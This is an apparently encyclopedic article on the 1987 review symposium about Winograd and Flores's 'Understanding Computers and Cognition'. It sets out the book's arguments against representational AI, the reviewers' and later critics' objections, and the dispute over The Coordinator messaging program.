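# The 1987 review symposium on "Understanding Computers and Cognition" in the journal Artificial Intelligence

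## The book, its reviewers and the form of the exchange

In February 1987 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed four reviews of the book *Understanding Computers and Cognition: A New Foundation for Design*, followed by a reply from its authors, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Winograd was a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Flores had been a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile. They argued that research in artificial intelligence (AI) rested on a mistaken picture of human thought and language, and that engineers should stop trying to build machines that understand and instead build tools that help people work together.

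The bibliographic database dblp lists the pieces in order under *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 31*. André Vellino's review comes first (pages 213 to 220), followed by those of Mark Stefik and Daniel Bobrow (220 to 226), Lucy Suchman (227 to 232) and William Clancey (232 to 250). Clancey's takes up about half of the reviews' pages. Winograd and Flores replied on pages 250 to 261, and the reviewers did not respond to them in that issue. "Circumscribing with Sets", Donald Perlis's paper on the formal logic of common-sense reasoning, appears a few pages before the reviews and is the sort of research that Winograd and Flores doubted.

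The book was new when it was reviewed. The heading of Suchman's review, *Understanding computers and cognition* (1987), lists it as a 207-page book published by Ablex in 1986 and priced at $24.95. Addison-Wesley also published an edition, and the jacket text of *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1987) calls the approach "important and controversial".

### Winograd, Flores and SHRDLU

Much of the controversy came from Winograd's background. Between 1968 and 1970, as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations in English about coloured blocks on a table. A user could type "Raise the red cube" and watch a simulated arm lift it. The program could also answer questions about the scene and explain why it had made a move. *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002) describes SHRDLU as a combination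 of a parser for grammar, a component for meaning and a set of problem-solving programs that made logical deductions. All of them drew on a complete internal description of the blocks.

For some years SHRDLU was the leading model of what AI could be. Riegler, in *Konstruierte Illusionen*, a German essay on the book, traces this to two hopes. SHRDLU embodied what the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later called the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that manipulating symbols is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Researchers also expected that once they had mastered a tiny world of blocks, they could enlarge it until it was as complex as everyday life.

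Winograd moved to Stanford in 1973 and also did research at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, PARC, according to the abstract of Winograd (1991), *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*. In those years he worked on KRL, a "knowledge representation language" in which programmers could describe objects and attach procedures for reasoning about them. The abstract of *An Overview of KRL* presents it as a language for "understander systems". Winograd's partner on KRL was Bobrow, so one of the book's later reviewers had helped Winograd build the kind of system that the book rejects. Their joint report on the first version of KRL is Bobrow and Winograd (1977), *Experience with KRL-0*.

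Riegler writes that Winograd's attempt to build up meaning from formal elements in a representation language failed because the possible cases multiplied faster than any programmer could foresee them. Two people then helped Winograd develop a theory out of this failure. One was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, and Winograd credits their conversations with a "complete shift of research direction". The other was Flores, who had been Allende's minister of economics and of finance and had worked with the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer on a computer system for steering the Chilean economy. After the coup of 1973, the new regime imprisoned Flores for three years and would release him only if he had a job abroad. Two professors in Winograd's department found the money for one. Winograd told Vendelø that he had never heard of Flores until a Chilean scientist, Francisco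 Varela, asked about him at a meeting. Flores gave Winograd a book on the philosophy of science, and they began to talk and decided to write a paper, which became a monograph and then a book.

AI researchers could answer Dreyfus by saying that he knew too little about programming. Seymour Papert of MIT complained that Dreyfus had declared impossible some programs that a beginner could write. They could not say this of Terry Winograd, who had written SHRDLU and co-wrote the new book, and Riegler thinks that is why the book hurt them more than Dreyfus's criticism had.

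Some of the irritation predates the book. In January 1983 the French newspaper Le Monde published an interview with Winograd about the book's themes, *The Homo Sapiens and the Thinking Robot*. John McCarthy, who had built up Stanford's AI laboratory, kept an English translation on a laboratory computer, where he and several colleagues added comments. One reads, "Oh, what fun there will be in taking this book apart!" A colleague who signed as HPM wrote that philosophical pronouncements were no substitute for experimental results. These are informal remarks on a translated newspaper interview, and one commenter partly blamed the interviewer. They are good evidence of the mood at Stanford, but they don't reliably show what the same people would have thought of the finished argument.

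### The argument of the book

Winograd and Flores aimed at what they called the rationalistic tradition, the view that thinking is reasoning over explicit descriptions of an objective world. In Flores and Winograd (1986), *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, the introduction presents questions such as "Can computers think?" as questions to dissolve, because they arise only for someone who already holds that view. The case against it comes down to five premises:

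1. Skilled activity does not normally run on representations. A representation is a symbol or structure, in a mind or a program, that stands for something in the world.
2. Representations arise at breakdowns, when something interrupts smooth activity and makes a tool or an assumption noticeable.
3. A program has only the objects and properties that its designers selected.
4. So a program cannot understand as people do.
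5. So engineers should design computers as tools for human communication.

The numbered list makes the book look more orderly than it is. Riegler calls the book a patchwork of arguments that do not always lead into one another, with little strict proof and few worked examples. The authors say they did not try to write a scholarly book. The list is still useful because a critic can accept some steps and reject others.

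The first two premises come from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose example was a hammer. A carpenter driving nails pays attention to the boards and the joint, and doesn't think of the hammer as an object with a weight, a handle and a steel head. Heidegger's term for the way a tool goes unnoticed in smooth use is readiness-to-hand. If the head works loose, or the hammer is too heavy for a small pin, the carpenter stops to look at the hammer and only then sees it as a thing with properties that one might list. Winograd and Flores call such an interruption a breakdown. The word is their own choice, since Riegler notes that Heidegger's German has no direct equivalent.

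The example directly shows only what the carpenter notices. Premise 1 is a broader claim about what makes the hammering work, and a defender of symbolic AI could reply that the skill runs on representations the carpenter is unaware of. *Understanding Computers and Cognition* also draws on the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana to support the premise. In Maturana's account, an organism and its surroundings keep triggering changes in each other's structure, a process called structural coupling. Cognition consists in this history of mutual adjustment and involves no inner picture of the surroundings.

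Premise 3 concerns programs rather than people. A program starts with a list of properties that the carpenter notices only after the hammer fails. Its designers decide beforehand which objects exist, which features they have and which choices can come up, so the program fails when a situation depends on something they left out. Winograd later called this the blindness of representation. The designers can add the missing case, but according to Riegler, each new case brings its own ambiguities and the list is never complete.

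Winograd and Flores argue that people get by because they have a background of shared practices and concerns, which lets them understand one another and which nobody can write down in full. "Relevance always comes from a pre-orientation within a background," they write. They draw here on Hans-Georg Gadamer, a philosopher of interpretation, who held that prejudices, in the sense of judgements we bring with us, allow us to experience things as meaningful. According to Riegler, they accept that exact rules over symbols are enough in some formal situations, and deny only that most human thinking is like this.

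About a hundred pages in, Winograd and Flores ask whether a program could learn what its designers forgot, and they distinguish three kinds of learning. In their view, adjusting parameters produces nothing new, and forming concepts by combination cannot go beyond the elements the designers supplied. Structural evolution could in principle do so, but it took nature billions of years, and they saw no prospect of repeating the process in a machine. Riegler considers that last answer outdated, because Ingo Rechenberg had used evolutionary methods to optimise technical systems in 1973, well before the book, and the field of genetic algorithms developed shortly after it. He also thinks Winograd and Flores looked too much at how symbolic programs perform and too little at how a system might learn to go beyond the structures a programmer had imposed.

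The comments in McCarthy's file contain another, serious objection. Winograd had said in the interview that a computer would never handle all unforeseen situations. The commenter answers that designers need only foresee situations in sufficient generality, and the program will then react properly to cases that nobody foresaw in detail. This is an objection to the step from premise 3 to premise 4, not to premise 3 itself, since a finite stock of objects and properties may cover an unlimited range of circumstances if the designers choose it well. Neither side could show in 1983 whether anyone can choose it that well for ordinary life.

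A second argument for premise 4 comes from speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed. On this theory, to speak is to act, and often to commit oneself. In his interview with Le Monde, Winograd gave the example of "I will come tomorrow", after which the speaker owes the other person a visit. He said a computer cannot give its word because it is not a member of society. One commenter replies that a computer might well be able to do what it said it would do. The two sides mean different things by a promise. The commenter is right if a promise is a reliable forecast of one's own behaviour, but if it requires somebody whom others can hold to account, reliability is not enough and the objection fails.

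Winograd told Vendelø in 2000 that thinking is a purely mechanical process and the brain a very complex mechanical system. He, at least, therefore rejects the idea that the mind is more than a mechanism, which premise 4 could easily be taken to claim. He did not believe that thinking about a dog activates something like a computer's symbol for "dog". He added that he saw no limit in principle on artificial intelligence, though he expected the biology to take a long time. The interview took place thirteen years after the symposium and gives the view of only one of the two authors, but it narrows the dispute to whether symbols are the right mechanism.

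The subtitle, *A New Foundation for Design*, refers to the fifth premise. If language is primarily a way of making commitments and only secondarily a carrier of information, a computer can be useful by keeping track of the commitments people make to each other. This approach to software became known as the language/action perspective. Its unit is the conversation for action, a sequence of requests, promises, counteroffers and reports through which people agree on work and finish it. Flores and Winograd's own example was The Coordinator, an office messaging program built around such conversations. Premise 5 does not logically depend on premise 4. Someone could build good tools for communication while believing that machines will some day understand, or accept that they never will and still prefer to build something else. Flores and Winograd connect the two premises with a broader claim, that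 "in designing tools we are designing ways of being." On this view, a false theory of thought leads to bad machines and, through them, to worse ways of working.

### The reviewers

Most of the reviewers whose jobs are on record worked near Winograd. He was an associate professor in Stanford's computer science department from 1979 to 1989 (Winograd 2025, *Curriculum Vitae*).

Stefik and Bobrow worked together at Xerox PARC on programming languages and tools for AI. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence Programming* (Bobrow and Stefik, 1986), their survey of the field for *Science* a year before the symposium, argued that people judge a program by whether they can understand and change it easily, as well as by whether it does its job. At PARC they built Loops, a programming system, with Sanjay Mittal. In *Computer Support for Developing Common Ground*, Stefik recalls that a paper of Bobrow's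 first interested him in representation, and that KRL inspired his own representation system, UNITS, which later became the basis of a commercial product. Stefik also wrote "On book reviews: policy and progress" for the review section of *Artificial Intelligence* four volumes after the symposium (listed in *From the journals*).

Clancey was in the same department as Winograd. The title page of Clancey (1986), *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, dated July 1986, lists him there and in Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory. He worked on expert systems, which are programs that solve problems in one specialty using rules and facts taken from experts, and particularly on their use in medicine and teaching. Before the journal printed his review, he published a shorter, 13-page version as a Stanford report, Clancey (1986), *Review of Winograd and Flores' understanding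 computers and cognition*.

Suchman studied how people deal with machines. Her book *Plans and Situated Actions: The Problem of Human-Machine Communication* popularized the term situated action, the view that people act by responding to circumstances and use plans as resources, rather than executing them as a computer executes a program. The book appears alongside Winograd and Flores's in *Contemplating Minds* (Clancey, Smoliar and Stefik, 1994), which reprinted the symposium. dblp lists no employer for Suchman, and for Vellino, whose review opened the exchange, it lists only a name and the review's length of eight pages.

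## Whether understanding can be built from representations

West and Travis (1991), in *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence*, write that colleagues in AI savaged the book in personal comments and that some called Winograd a turncoat. They found the published reviews more temperate but still saw them as a sign of how badly the field took criticism.

This judgement is second-hand and broad. West and Travis mention Suchman and Clancey as reviewers who, like themselves, saw value in examining the field's usual perspective. Their complaint is therefore probably aimed more at Vellino and at Stefik and Bobrow (1987), but they quote neither review and do not say which premises either attacked.

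*Searching Beyond Reason* (Bobrow and Stefik, 1987), a comment that Bobrow and Stefik were revising in January 1987, a month before the symposium, is firmer evidence of how they thought about reasoning at the time. It responds to a paper by Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who had begun to doubt that logical deduction could account for human thought. McDermott's example was a paper clip that might serve as a key chain. To decide whether it would work, a program needs facts about wire, holes, bending and the usual size of keys, and McDermott had wanted to state them all in logic and let deduction combine them. Bobrow and Stefik answer that logic can show that a line of reasoning is sound but cannot find it. Finding it takes search guided by knowledge, which they define as "codified experience". They call the hope for a single representation to which one can simply add facts "a bit of a pipe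 dream", and think programmers discover what a program lacks by running it in front of an expert.

The paper does not mention Winograd and Flores, so it cannot substitute for the review. But it does show that Stefik and Bobrow believed in reasoning over representations and rejected its simplest version, in which researchers write down the facts first and leave the rest to deduction.

### Skill without representations

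The book supports its first premise, that skilled activity does not normally rely on representations, with more than the example of the carpenter's hammer. Himanka's *Ohjelmoinnin fenomenologisista lähtökohdista*, a Finnish essay on the book's philosophical roots, retells the book's example of someone chairing a tense meeting of about fifteen people. The chair cannot avoid acting, because saying nothing also affects the meeting. The chair has no chance to step outside and think, and nobody can predict whether cutting a speaker short will calm the room or start another quarrel. During the meeting, the chair has no stable representation of it, and the chair's words change the meeting even when they describe it. Afterwards one can work out who was allied with whom, but that account is one interpretation among several.

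Most of the meeting example concerns time pressure and uncertainty, which a defender of symbolic AI can accept. A player in a five-minute chess game can't pause to think either, yet a chess program copes with the same time limit by searching a representation of the board very fast. The point about stability is harder to dismiss, since the chair has no finished model of the meeting to consult. But the example doesn't show that the chair has no model at all, because a partial model that changes every minute would still count as one.

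Winograd and Flores's other example comes from Maturana's early work on frogs. A frog's optic nerve responds to a small moving dot, which helps the frog catch flies. According to Himanka, Winograd and Flores conclude that the frog has no representation of a fly. The observer, who can see both the frog and its prey, supplies the word "fly". Maturana explains memory in the same way. According to O'Malley's (1988) summary of the theory in *Book Reviews*, recall does not require a stored item that stands for the thing recalled. When certain conditions recur, the nervous system only has to produce behaviour that an observer would class as a repetition.

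The argument depends largely on what counts as a representation. If representing flies requires a concept of them, the frog plainly doesn't represent them. If it requires only a signal that tracks something in the world and guides action accordingly, the frog does, and the premise is false of frogs and probably of carpenters. Winograd and Flores need a definition between these two, strict enough to exclude the signals in the frog's optic nerve but loose enough to include an AI program's data structures, which involve no concept of flies either.

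O'Malley reports from research on software use that people often act first, look at what happened, and only then recognise it as what they had wanted. O'Malley also cites a 1988 study by Mayes, Draper, McGregor and Oatley, which tested how well people recalled the screens of the word processor MacWrite, and takes the results to suggest that people do not use all the information in front of them. An analyst who lists everything a user must know to operate a program may therefore be listing things that no user has in mind. This evidence supports the premise better than the hammer example does, because it concerns what people retain rather than how the activity feels, but it shows only that people store less than a full description.

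Probably no finding could refute the premise. Riegler reports that Michael Mohnhaupt and Klaus Rehkämper, who reviewed the German translation in 1990, thought the book had so little empirical content that its claims were largely unfalsifiable. They thought that replacing existing cognitive science with its theory would have been a serious step backwards. The complaint about falsifiability seems fair for the biological part of the argument. Whatever structure a neuroscientist found in a carpenter's brain, a follower of Maturana could call it a change triggered by the surroundings and deny that it represented anything.

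Even if the premise is true, it counts against only one way of building machines, because if people can hammer without representations, perhaps a robot can too. Rodney Brooks was building such robots at MIT by the early 1990s. According to Riegler, they had cognitive skills without any symbolic representation or planning, though Brooks denied getting the idea from German philosophy. To conclude that no program can understand, Winograd and Flores also need their claim that a program has only the objects and properties its designers selected.

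### Water in the refrigerator

In their best-known example for that claim, one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first person looks, finds none and asks where it is, and the other replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

It is true that a refrigerator with an eggplant in it contains water, but no thirsty person would accept that answer. If "water" simply stands for a chemical substance, and the sentence is true whenever that substance is in the refrigerator, the thirsty person has no grounds for complaint. A narrower definition, such as "enough liquid water to drink", rules out the eggplant but fails for people with other purposes. For someone who wants to store photographic film and is worried about damp, a few drops of condensation on the back wall count as water, and a sealed bottle on the shelf hardly matters. For a cook with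 dough to mix, a mouthful at the bottom of a jug satisfies the definition but is useless. A programmer can add a sense of the word for each of these people, but each new sense brings in another human concern, and the list of concerns has no obvious end.

Winograd and Flores conclude that people can judge few statements true or false without an unstated background, but they do not think this makes conversation hopeless. On O'Malley's reading, they hold that language needs no objective criterion of meaning. In this view, speakers must be attuned enough to each other that breakdowns are rare, and committed to talking things through when one occurs, as the speaker in the kitchen begins to do by asking "where?"

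John McCarthy read the book soon after it appeared and especially liked this example, along with the frog and the hammer. In *Winograd's vagueness*, a short note from April 1986, McCarthy (1986) complained that Winograd had not bothered to present the attack on the rationalistic view, which McCarthy would otherwise have answered. But he admitted that some of the book's examples "present problems for previous formalizations used in AI". Handling them would require a considerable extension of non-monotonic reasoning, and perhaps also formalized contexts, which McCarthy had recently begun to study.

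In non-monotonic reasoning, unlike in ordinary logic, a new premise can remove a conclusion that already follows. A program could assume by default that anyone who asks about water wants a drink, and drop the assumption when told that the person is carrying a roll of film. A formalized context would make a sentence's truth depend on the setting. "There is water in the refrigerator" could then be false in the context of a thirsty guest and true in the context of a botany lesson, and further rules would govern what carries over between contexts. McCarthy did not work the example through, and this is only a sketch of how the two tools might apply.

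They do answer the charge that a program must give "water" one fixed definition, but the program still has to choose the right context. It must recognise from the film, the hour or the tone of voice which concern is at stake, and any rule for recognising it will have exceptions. Winograd and Flores could say that a background provides this recognition, and McCarthy could reply that non-monotonic reasoning is meant to handle exceptions. Neither reply establishes how many contexts ordinary life requires, or whether a manageable number of general ones would do.

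O'Malley noticed the same gap. Winograd and Flores claim that people can never make all their implicit beliefs explicit, and O'Malley could not tell whether they meant this as a point of logic or as a practical difficulty. The eggplant example cannot establish the logical version, because the failure of a few definitions doesn't prove that every definition will fail. It does make the practical version plausible, but practical difficulties depend on the methods available. Riegler mentions a related doubt among technically minded readers, who wondered whether more engineering might overcome some of the supposed impossibilities. Winograd and Flores also hold that spelling out the unspoken never ends, but this does not settle the matter, because an account that is never finished can still be useful, as dictionaries are.

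### The charge of a straw man

O'Malley, whose review was not part of the symposium, objected more bluntly that Winograd and Flores attack a straw man when they accuse AI researchers of holding that words get their meaning by corresponding to things in the world. Few people would deny that language depends on a shared background, but it also has to refer to the world somehow, and one can say so without believing that words simply match objects.

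Thomas Gordon, a researcher in AI and law based in Germany, gave this objection a more technical form. Winograd and Flores read Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis as requiring symbols that refer to objects and properties. Gordon (1992), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that one could drop this requirement and still hold that the right kind of symbol processing is necessary and sufficient for higher forms of intelligent behaviour. This avoids the correspondence theory, but leaves unclear how symbols that stand for nothing would help a robot fetch a glass of water.

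Some researchers did hold roughly the view that Winograd and Flores attacked. West and Travis quote a 1987 textbook by Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson, in which a formal description of the world begins with sets of objects, functions and relations. West and Travis add that these sets include only what the builder considers important to the problem, which is almost exactly what Winograd and Flores claim about programs. Genesereth and Nilsson even write that a spider "must use quite a bit of knowledge about materials and structures" to spin a web.

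Bobrow and Stefik fit the book's description of AI much less well. They wanted several representations of the same knowledge, expected the choice of vocabulary to produce surprises, and thought that anyone who wrote down knowledge without testing it was retreating to Aristotelian science at its worst. So O'Malley was right that the book makes AI look more uniform than it was.

But the objection applies mainly to the book's account of meaning. The eggplant causes trouble even for a programmer with a subtle theory of reference, because the programmer still has to decide what the program will distinguish. West and Travis think this problem eventually arises for any program that works on an internal copy of the world. A small domain postpones it until researchers try to extend the program to a larger one.

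### The charge of inconsistency

Gordon's main argument is that Winograd and Flores use the word "intelligence" in a way that contradicts their own view of language. They take from Heidegger and Gadamer the view that words have no fixed meaning outside a context of use. Yet when they deny that AI is possible, Gordon argues, they treat "intelligence" as the name of one definite thing, human intelligence, and find that computers lack it. This is the rationalistic way of using words that they tell their readers to give up. If they are right about language, whether a machine can be intelligent has no general answer. One can only ask whether it is useful to call a particular system intelligent in a particular setting.

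Gordon compares this with the law. A legislature writes "reasonable cause" into a statute without defining it, because it cannot foresee every case, and the courts decide what the phrase covers as cases arise. Gordon would have people judge AI systems the same way, by whether customers find a product useful, whether a model of a mental process survives testing, or whether the people affected by an expert system's decision can challenge it. Gordon also mentions a project at the German National Research Center for Computer Science to build a small robot with the intelligence of a lizard. Nothing Winograd and Flores say about human language shows that this project must fail.

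The objection works against a flat statement that intelligent machines are impossible, but less well against the rest of the book. In their introduction, Winograd and Flores already treat "Can computers think?" as a question to dissolve, which is close to what Gordon recommends. They also predict that a system that imitates human abilities in a limited way "will intrude with apparently irregular and incomprehensible breakdowns." An engineer can check this without defining intelligence, by watching people use the system. Gordon also concedes that the projects Winograd and Flores criticise aimed at human levels of performance. The researchers chose the human standard themselves, so critics who hold them to it are respecting the context.

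Winograd soon stated the claim more narrowly, in terms that did not rule out a differently conceived AI. In April 1987, two months after the symposium, he presented the paper *Thinking machines* at a Stanford conference. He wrote in its abstract that there was more truth in the criticisms of AI than in the enthusiastic predictions, and that AI "as now conceived" was limited to a very particular kind of intelligence. According to West and Travis, he also separated the dream of duplicating all of human intelligence from the field's technical programme, whose techniques could be useful whether or not the dream came true.

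### Intelligent behaviour and understanding

The book's critics and defenders often confuse the claim that machines cannot be built to behave intelligently with the claim that computers cannot understand, though the two need different evidence. An online guide paraphrases Flores and Winograd as arguing the first, that "one cannot construct machines that exhibit intelligent behavior". Searle's Chinese room thought experiment depends on distinguishing the two. In Gordon's summary, Searle would not credit a program with intelligence even if it translated convincingly between languages, because performance does not imply understanding.

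The claim about behaviour has turned out to be false. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, translate between languages and write working programs.

Winograd and Flores could answer that programming is a formal activity, and that they had always allowed for success in formal situations. But conversation and translation are not formal in that way. O'Malley reports that Winograd and Flores saw little future in research on natural language understanding or machine translation, yet millions of people now rely on programs that translate and that answer questions in plain language. These programs can still misjudge what is relevant to a request, and Winograd and Flores thought that judging relevance requires a background. But people also misjudge relevance, and their behaviour is still considered intelligent.

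Training a large language model consists mostly of adjusting billions of parameters until the model predicts text well. Winograd and Flores had dismissed parameter adjustment as a source of anything new. But no engineer gives the model a definition of water or a list of the reasons people look into refrigerators. It is therefore not limited to objects and properties its designers selected, so the book's argument that programs cannot understand because they have this limit does not apply to it. Riegler points out that in the 1950s the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask was already working on electromechanical devices that developed their own sensors, and so came to make distinctions that Pask had not built in.

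The outcome gives more support to the book's criticism of hand-written symbolic programs. Engineers got machines to handle ordinary language after they stopped trying to write down the background. Whether a trained network contains its own representations is a separate question, and the answer again depends on how strictly "representation" is defined.

None of this proves that the machines understand. By Winograd and Flores's account, speakers share meaning when breakdowns between them are rare and they are committed to dealing with the ones that occur. Language models now go a long way towards meeting the first condition, and they can also carry on the conversation after a misunderstanding. Whether they can be committed to anything depends on the older dispute about what a promise is. If a chatbot gives a customer false information, the customer complains to the company, because nothing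 anyone could do to the chatbot would count as holding it to its word. There is good reason to say that current models understand a great deal if understanding means using words appropriately in a wide range of situations, but not if it also requires accountability.

Winograd recently endorsed a book by the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith. In the endorsement, on Penguin Random House's website, Winograd writes that generative AI "does not represent lived meaning but produces coherent hallucinations from tokens", the fragments of text that a language model processes. Winograd thinks this limits its suitability for roles that call for "genuine understanding, care, and responsibility." An endorsement leaves no room for argument, and Winograd does not explain what representing lived meaning would involve. But Winograd grants that the output is coherent and does not repeat the claim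 that machines cannot behave intelligently. Care and responsibility have more to do with the argument about promises in "Understanding Computers and Cognition" than with its argument about representation.

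## What the argument meant for expert systems and office software

The book's fifth premise concerns what engineers should build. Two of the reviewers had spent years on that question, Clancey by working on expert systems and Suchman by studying people's everyday use of machines.

### Clancey and expert systems

As O'Malley explains in *Book Reviews*, Winograd and Flores thought that builders of expert systems had to assume they could state in advance what a system was for and what its actions would lead to. They argued that this assumption fails once people work with the system directly, because no simple set of goals and operations covers everything they might do with it. They similarly objected that software for helping managers make decisions was designed as if a manager's job were to pick the best option from a list, when the real difficulty lies in seeing how a particular situation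 gives rise to its options. They preferred to speak of supporting management rather than supporting decisions.

Clancey had reason to take this badly, but the report version of his review is subtitled "a favorable interpretation". The subtitle shows his overall verdict on the book, but not which premises he accepted or disputed. His later papers are not a reliable guide to his views in 1987, because he changed the direction of his research after that year.

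His line of work suggests two objections, whether or not he made them himself. One is that the book understates how much people rely on representations when they think before acting. A doctor with a puzzling patient lists the possible diseases and works out which test would tell them apart. *Guidon-Manage Revisited* (Clancey, 1993) describes a program from the end of his Stanford years that was meant to teach medical students this kind of thinking. It labelled each request for information about a patient by its purpose, such as "test hypothesis" or "ask follow-up question". The labels were supposed to help students follow an experienced doctor's reasoning and say what they did not know. For example, a student might see that the next step was to narrow down a suspected disease but not remember its subtypes.

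That student's case is consistent with premise 2, because being stuck is a breakdown, and Winograd and Flores expect representations to appear at breakdowns. Planning is harder to reconcile with the premise. A surgeon thinks through tomorrow's operation although nothing has gone wrong. If Winograd and Flores call this a breakdown too, the word no longer means an interruption. If they don't, people use representations more often than premise 2 implies. The objection does not affect premise 3, because a program's designers still choose which diseases and purposes it contains.

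The other objection is that the book neglects the practical benefits of expert systems. A program that recommends the right antibiotic is useful even if it understands nothing about illness. The objection is compatible with premise 4, which concerns understanding, but counts against premise 5, since a useful expert system is worth building.

The strength of this objection depends on whether people used the programs. Clancey worked on them from 1975 to 1987, and he writes that none of his medical programs was in routine use, "not even Mycin", the best known of them. In the early 1990s, most computer-based teaching still consisted of pages that students turned on a screen. Clancey put much of the blame on researchers' poor understanding of how to develop the programs and how people would use them, which is close to what Winograd and Flores had said about design. But his sponsors had paid him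 to find out what could be automated, and an unadopted research prototype is weaker evidence against expert systems than a failed product would be.

### Suchman's review

Summing up her 1987 review in *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) writes that the book's main contribution was to open up the practical side of system design "to a more extended theoretical and political landscape." This praises the questions the book raised but doesn't show what she thought of its answers in 1987.

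She wrote the summary eight years after the review, at the end of a public argument with Winograd and just after mentioning their friendship. The argument and the friendship may both have influenced it. It would also be a mistake to assume that the review already contained the objections she published in 1993.

### How The Coordinator handled a conversation

The Coordinator was the authors' own answer to the question of what to build. In *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, Winograd (1987) reports that organisations were already using it in sales, finance and planning. Its users first chose what kind of conversation to open, instead of starting with a blank message as in ordinary electronic mail.

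Suppose that Ruth, a manager, wants sales figures from Paul by Friday. The conversation might go like this:

1. Ruth makes a request. She picks "Request" from a menu and enters Paul's name, anyone who should receive a copy, a category for related conversations and a short description of the task. She writes the message itself in her own words. The program then asks for three optional dates: one for Paul's reply, one for the finished work and one for an alert. It records an open request that is waiting for Paul's answer.
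2. Paul makes a counteroffer. His menu also allows him to promise, to decline or to report that he has already done the work. When he picks "Counter-offer", the program drafts the words "No; I counter-offer", and he adds that he can deliver on Tuesday. The program records that the next move is Ruth's.
3. Ruth accepts, which turns Paul's counteroffer into a promise. She could also have cancelled the request or made a counteroffer of her own. The program now records a commitment by Paul, and each of them can call up a list of commitments that are still open.
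4. Paul reports completion. "Decline" has disappeared from his menu because he is already committed, though he can still cancel, with or without a new promise. He sends the figures and picks "Report-completion", and the program records that Ruth has yet to respond.
5. Ruth accepts the report by declaring that she is satisfied. The program marks the conversation as closed and stops showing it in the usual lists. If the figures leave out a region, she can reject the report instead, and Paul's promise is in force again.

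Ruth and Paul interpret each other's messages, and the program works only with the labels they choose. Winograd calls this a key design decision. If two people often have lunch together, a request can be the single word "Noon?" The Coordinator therefore does not need the kind of understanding that, according to premise 4, no program can have. It stores the fact that Paul owes Ruth something by Tuesday but has no description of what sales figures are.

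The stored labels let the program answer questions that ordinary mail of the time could not. A user can list the conversations in which somebody is waiting for a reply, and separately those in which the user has made a promise. An unanswered offer from a colleague belongs only in the first list. Winograd thought the program helped people mainly by showing them what they had taken on, so that they could renegotiate promises they could no longer keep, though it cannot make anyone keep a promise. He also noticed that the dates were surprisingly important in making conversations effective, and that many replies contained only the stock wording.

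To show what a designer might notice from the language/action perspective, Winograd used Jens Kaasbøll's study of a Norwegian hospital ward for children with breathing problems. Every day, the nurse who had given out the medicines sat down with each of the other nurses to compare their papers. On one fairly quiet day this lasted from 9:30 until almost 1:30, mostly because of interruptions and because someone else had the papers. The nurses spent at most thirty minutes on the papers, and most of that went on short conversations in which one reminded another of a forgotten test or they worked out why a medicine had not arrived.

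A designer who thinks of this work as copying information between forms would automate it and save nearly four hours. The nurses would then lose the time when they caught each other's omissions. Kaasbøll also found medicines missing from some of the cards. When he asked about them, a nurse explained that everyone knew the patient would get the medicines anyway, and someone had erased them only because the patient had been in intensive care. A database with the same gap would have misled anyone who lacked the nurses' background. The example is a good reason to ask what a form does for the people who fill it in, but nobody had built a system for the ward, so it cannot show that the perspective leads to better software.

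### Whether the program contradicts the book

O'Malley found the book's ideas stimulating but was disappointed by both its theory of design and its main example, The Coordinator. "Winograd and Flores promised much but didn't deliver," she writes in *Book Reviews*. She uses the book's own argument to criticize the program. When a conversation goes well, people do not notice its structure, just as a carpenter does not notice the hammer. The Coordinator makes them notice it, because they must decide whether each message is a request, an offer or a promise before they send it. Winograd and Flores admitted that the program did not suit every conversation, but O'Malley thought they had not justified it even for the conversations it was meant for.

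Winograd had a partial answer. He writes that users did not experience the labels as an additional chore, because choosing from a menu replaced typing and was often quicker. If so, the menu could become as unobtrusive with practice as the hammer. But he gives no measurements, and the claim is in tension with the program's other purpose. Flores had developed it from courses in which he trained people to communicate better, and he and Winograd write in the book that people are generally unaware of the commitments they make and can learn to recognise them. A tool that teaches people to notice their promises has to draw attention to them, at least for a while. Winograd and Flores wanted the program to be both unobtrusive and instructive, but they did not explain how it could be.

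A related difficulty concerns premise 3. The Coordinator, like any other program, has only the categories its designers chose. Paul can promise or decline, but he has no button for "I'll do it if you insist, though I think it's a waste of time." If he writes this in a free-form message, Ruth will understand it, but the program will still list her request as unanswered. This blindness is milder than the kind the book finds in AI programs, since a person reads every message and can make up for what the labels leave out. It becomes more serious if managers rely on the lists instead of the messages.

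### The dispute of 1993 to 1995

Suchman took up this last worry in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (Suchman 1993), at a conference in Milan in September 1993. She argued that a system built on speech act theory carries "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions."

Part of Suchman's case concerns speech act theory itself, which sorts utterances by what the speaker intends to do with them. People who study recordings of real conversations had found that a speaker's intention often takes shape during the utterance, in response to how the listener reacts. This would make it very hard to write a program that works out intentions on its own. The Coordinator avoids the problem by making the speaker choose a label, but Suchman objects that its designers have therefore assumed that an explicit intention is clearer and better than one left open.

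The rest of Suchman's case is about power. She borrows an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who studied how American teenagers talked about cars. Adults had put them in the category "teenagers", but some of them called themselves "hotrodders" and decided among themselves who counted as one and how a hotrodder should behave. For Sacks, a group that makes its own categories takes back some control from the people who had been classifying it. Suchman thinks The Coordinator does the reverse. Office workers already have elaborate ways of describing what they ask of each other, and the program replaces these with a scheme from outside. It also leaves a record that somebody can later use to call them to account.

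Suchman finds support in what the designers wrote. They promised to bring order to a "panicked, confused atmosphere", but also said they were designing mainly for organisations in which authority was already stable. She concludes that the program helps to reproduce an existing order. This is plausible, but the quotation is weaker evidence than she suggests, because software may work best where people know what others expect of them and still do little to keep the hierarchy in place.

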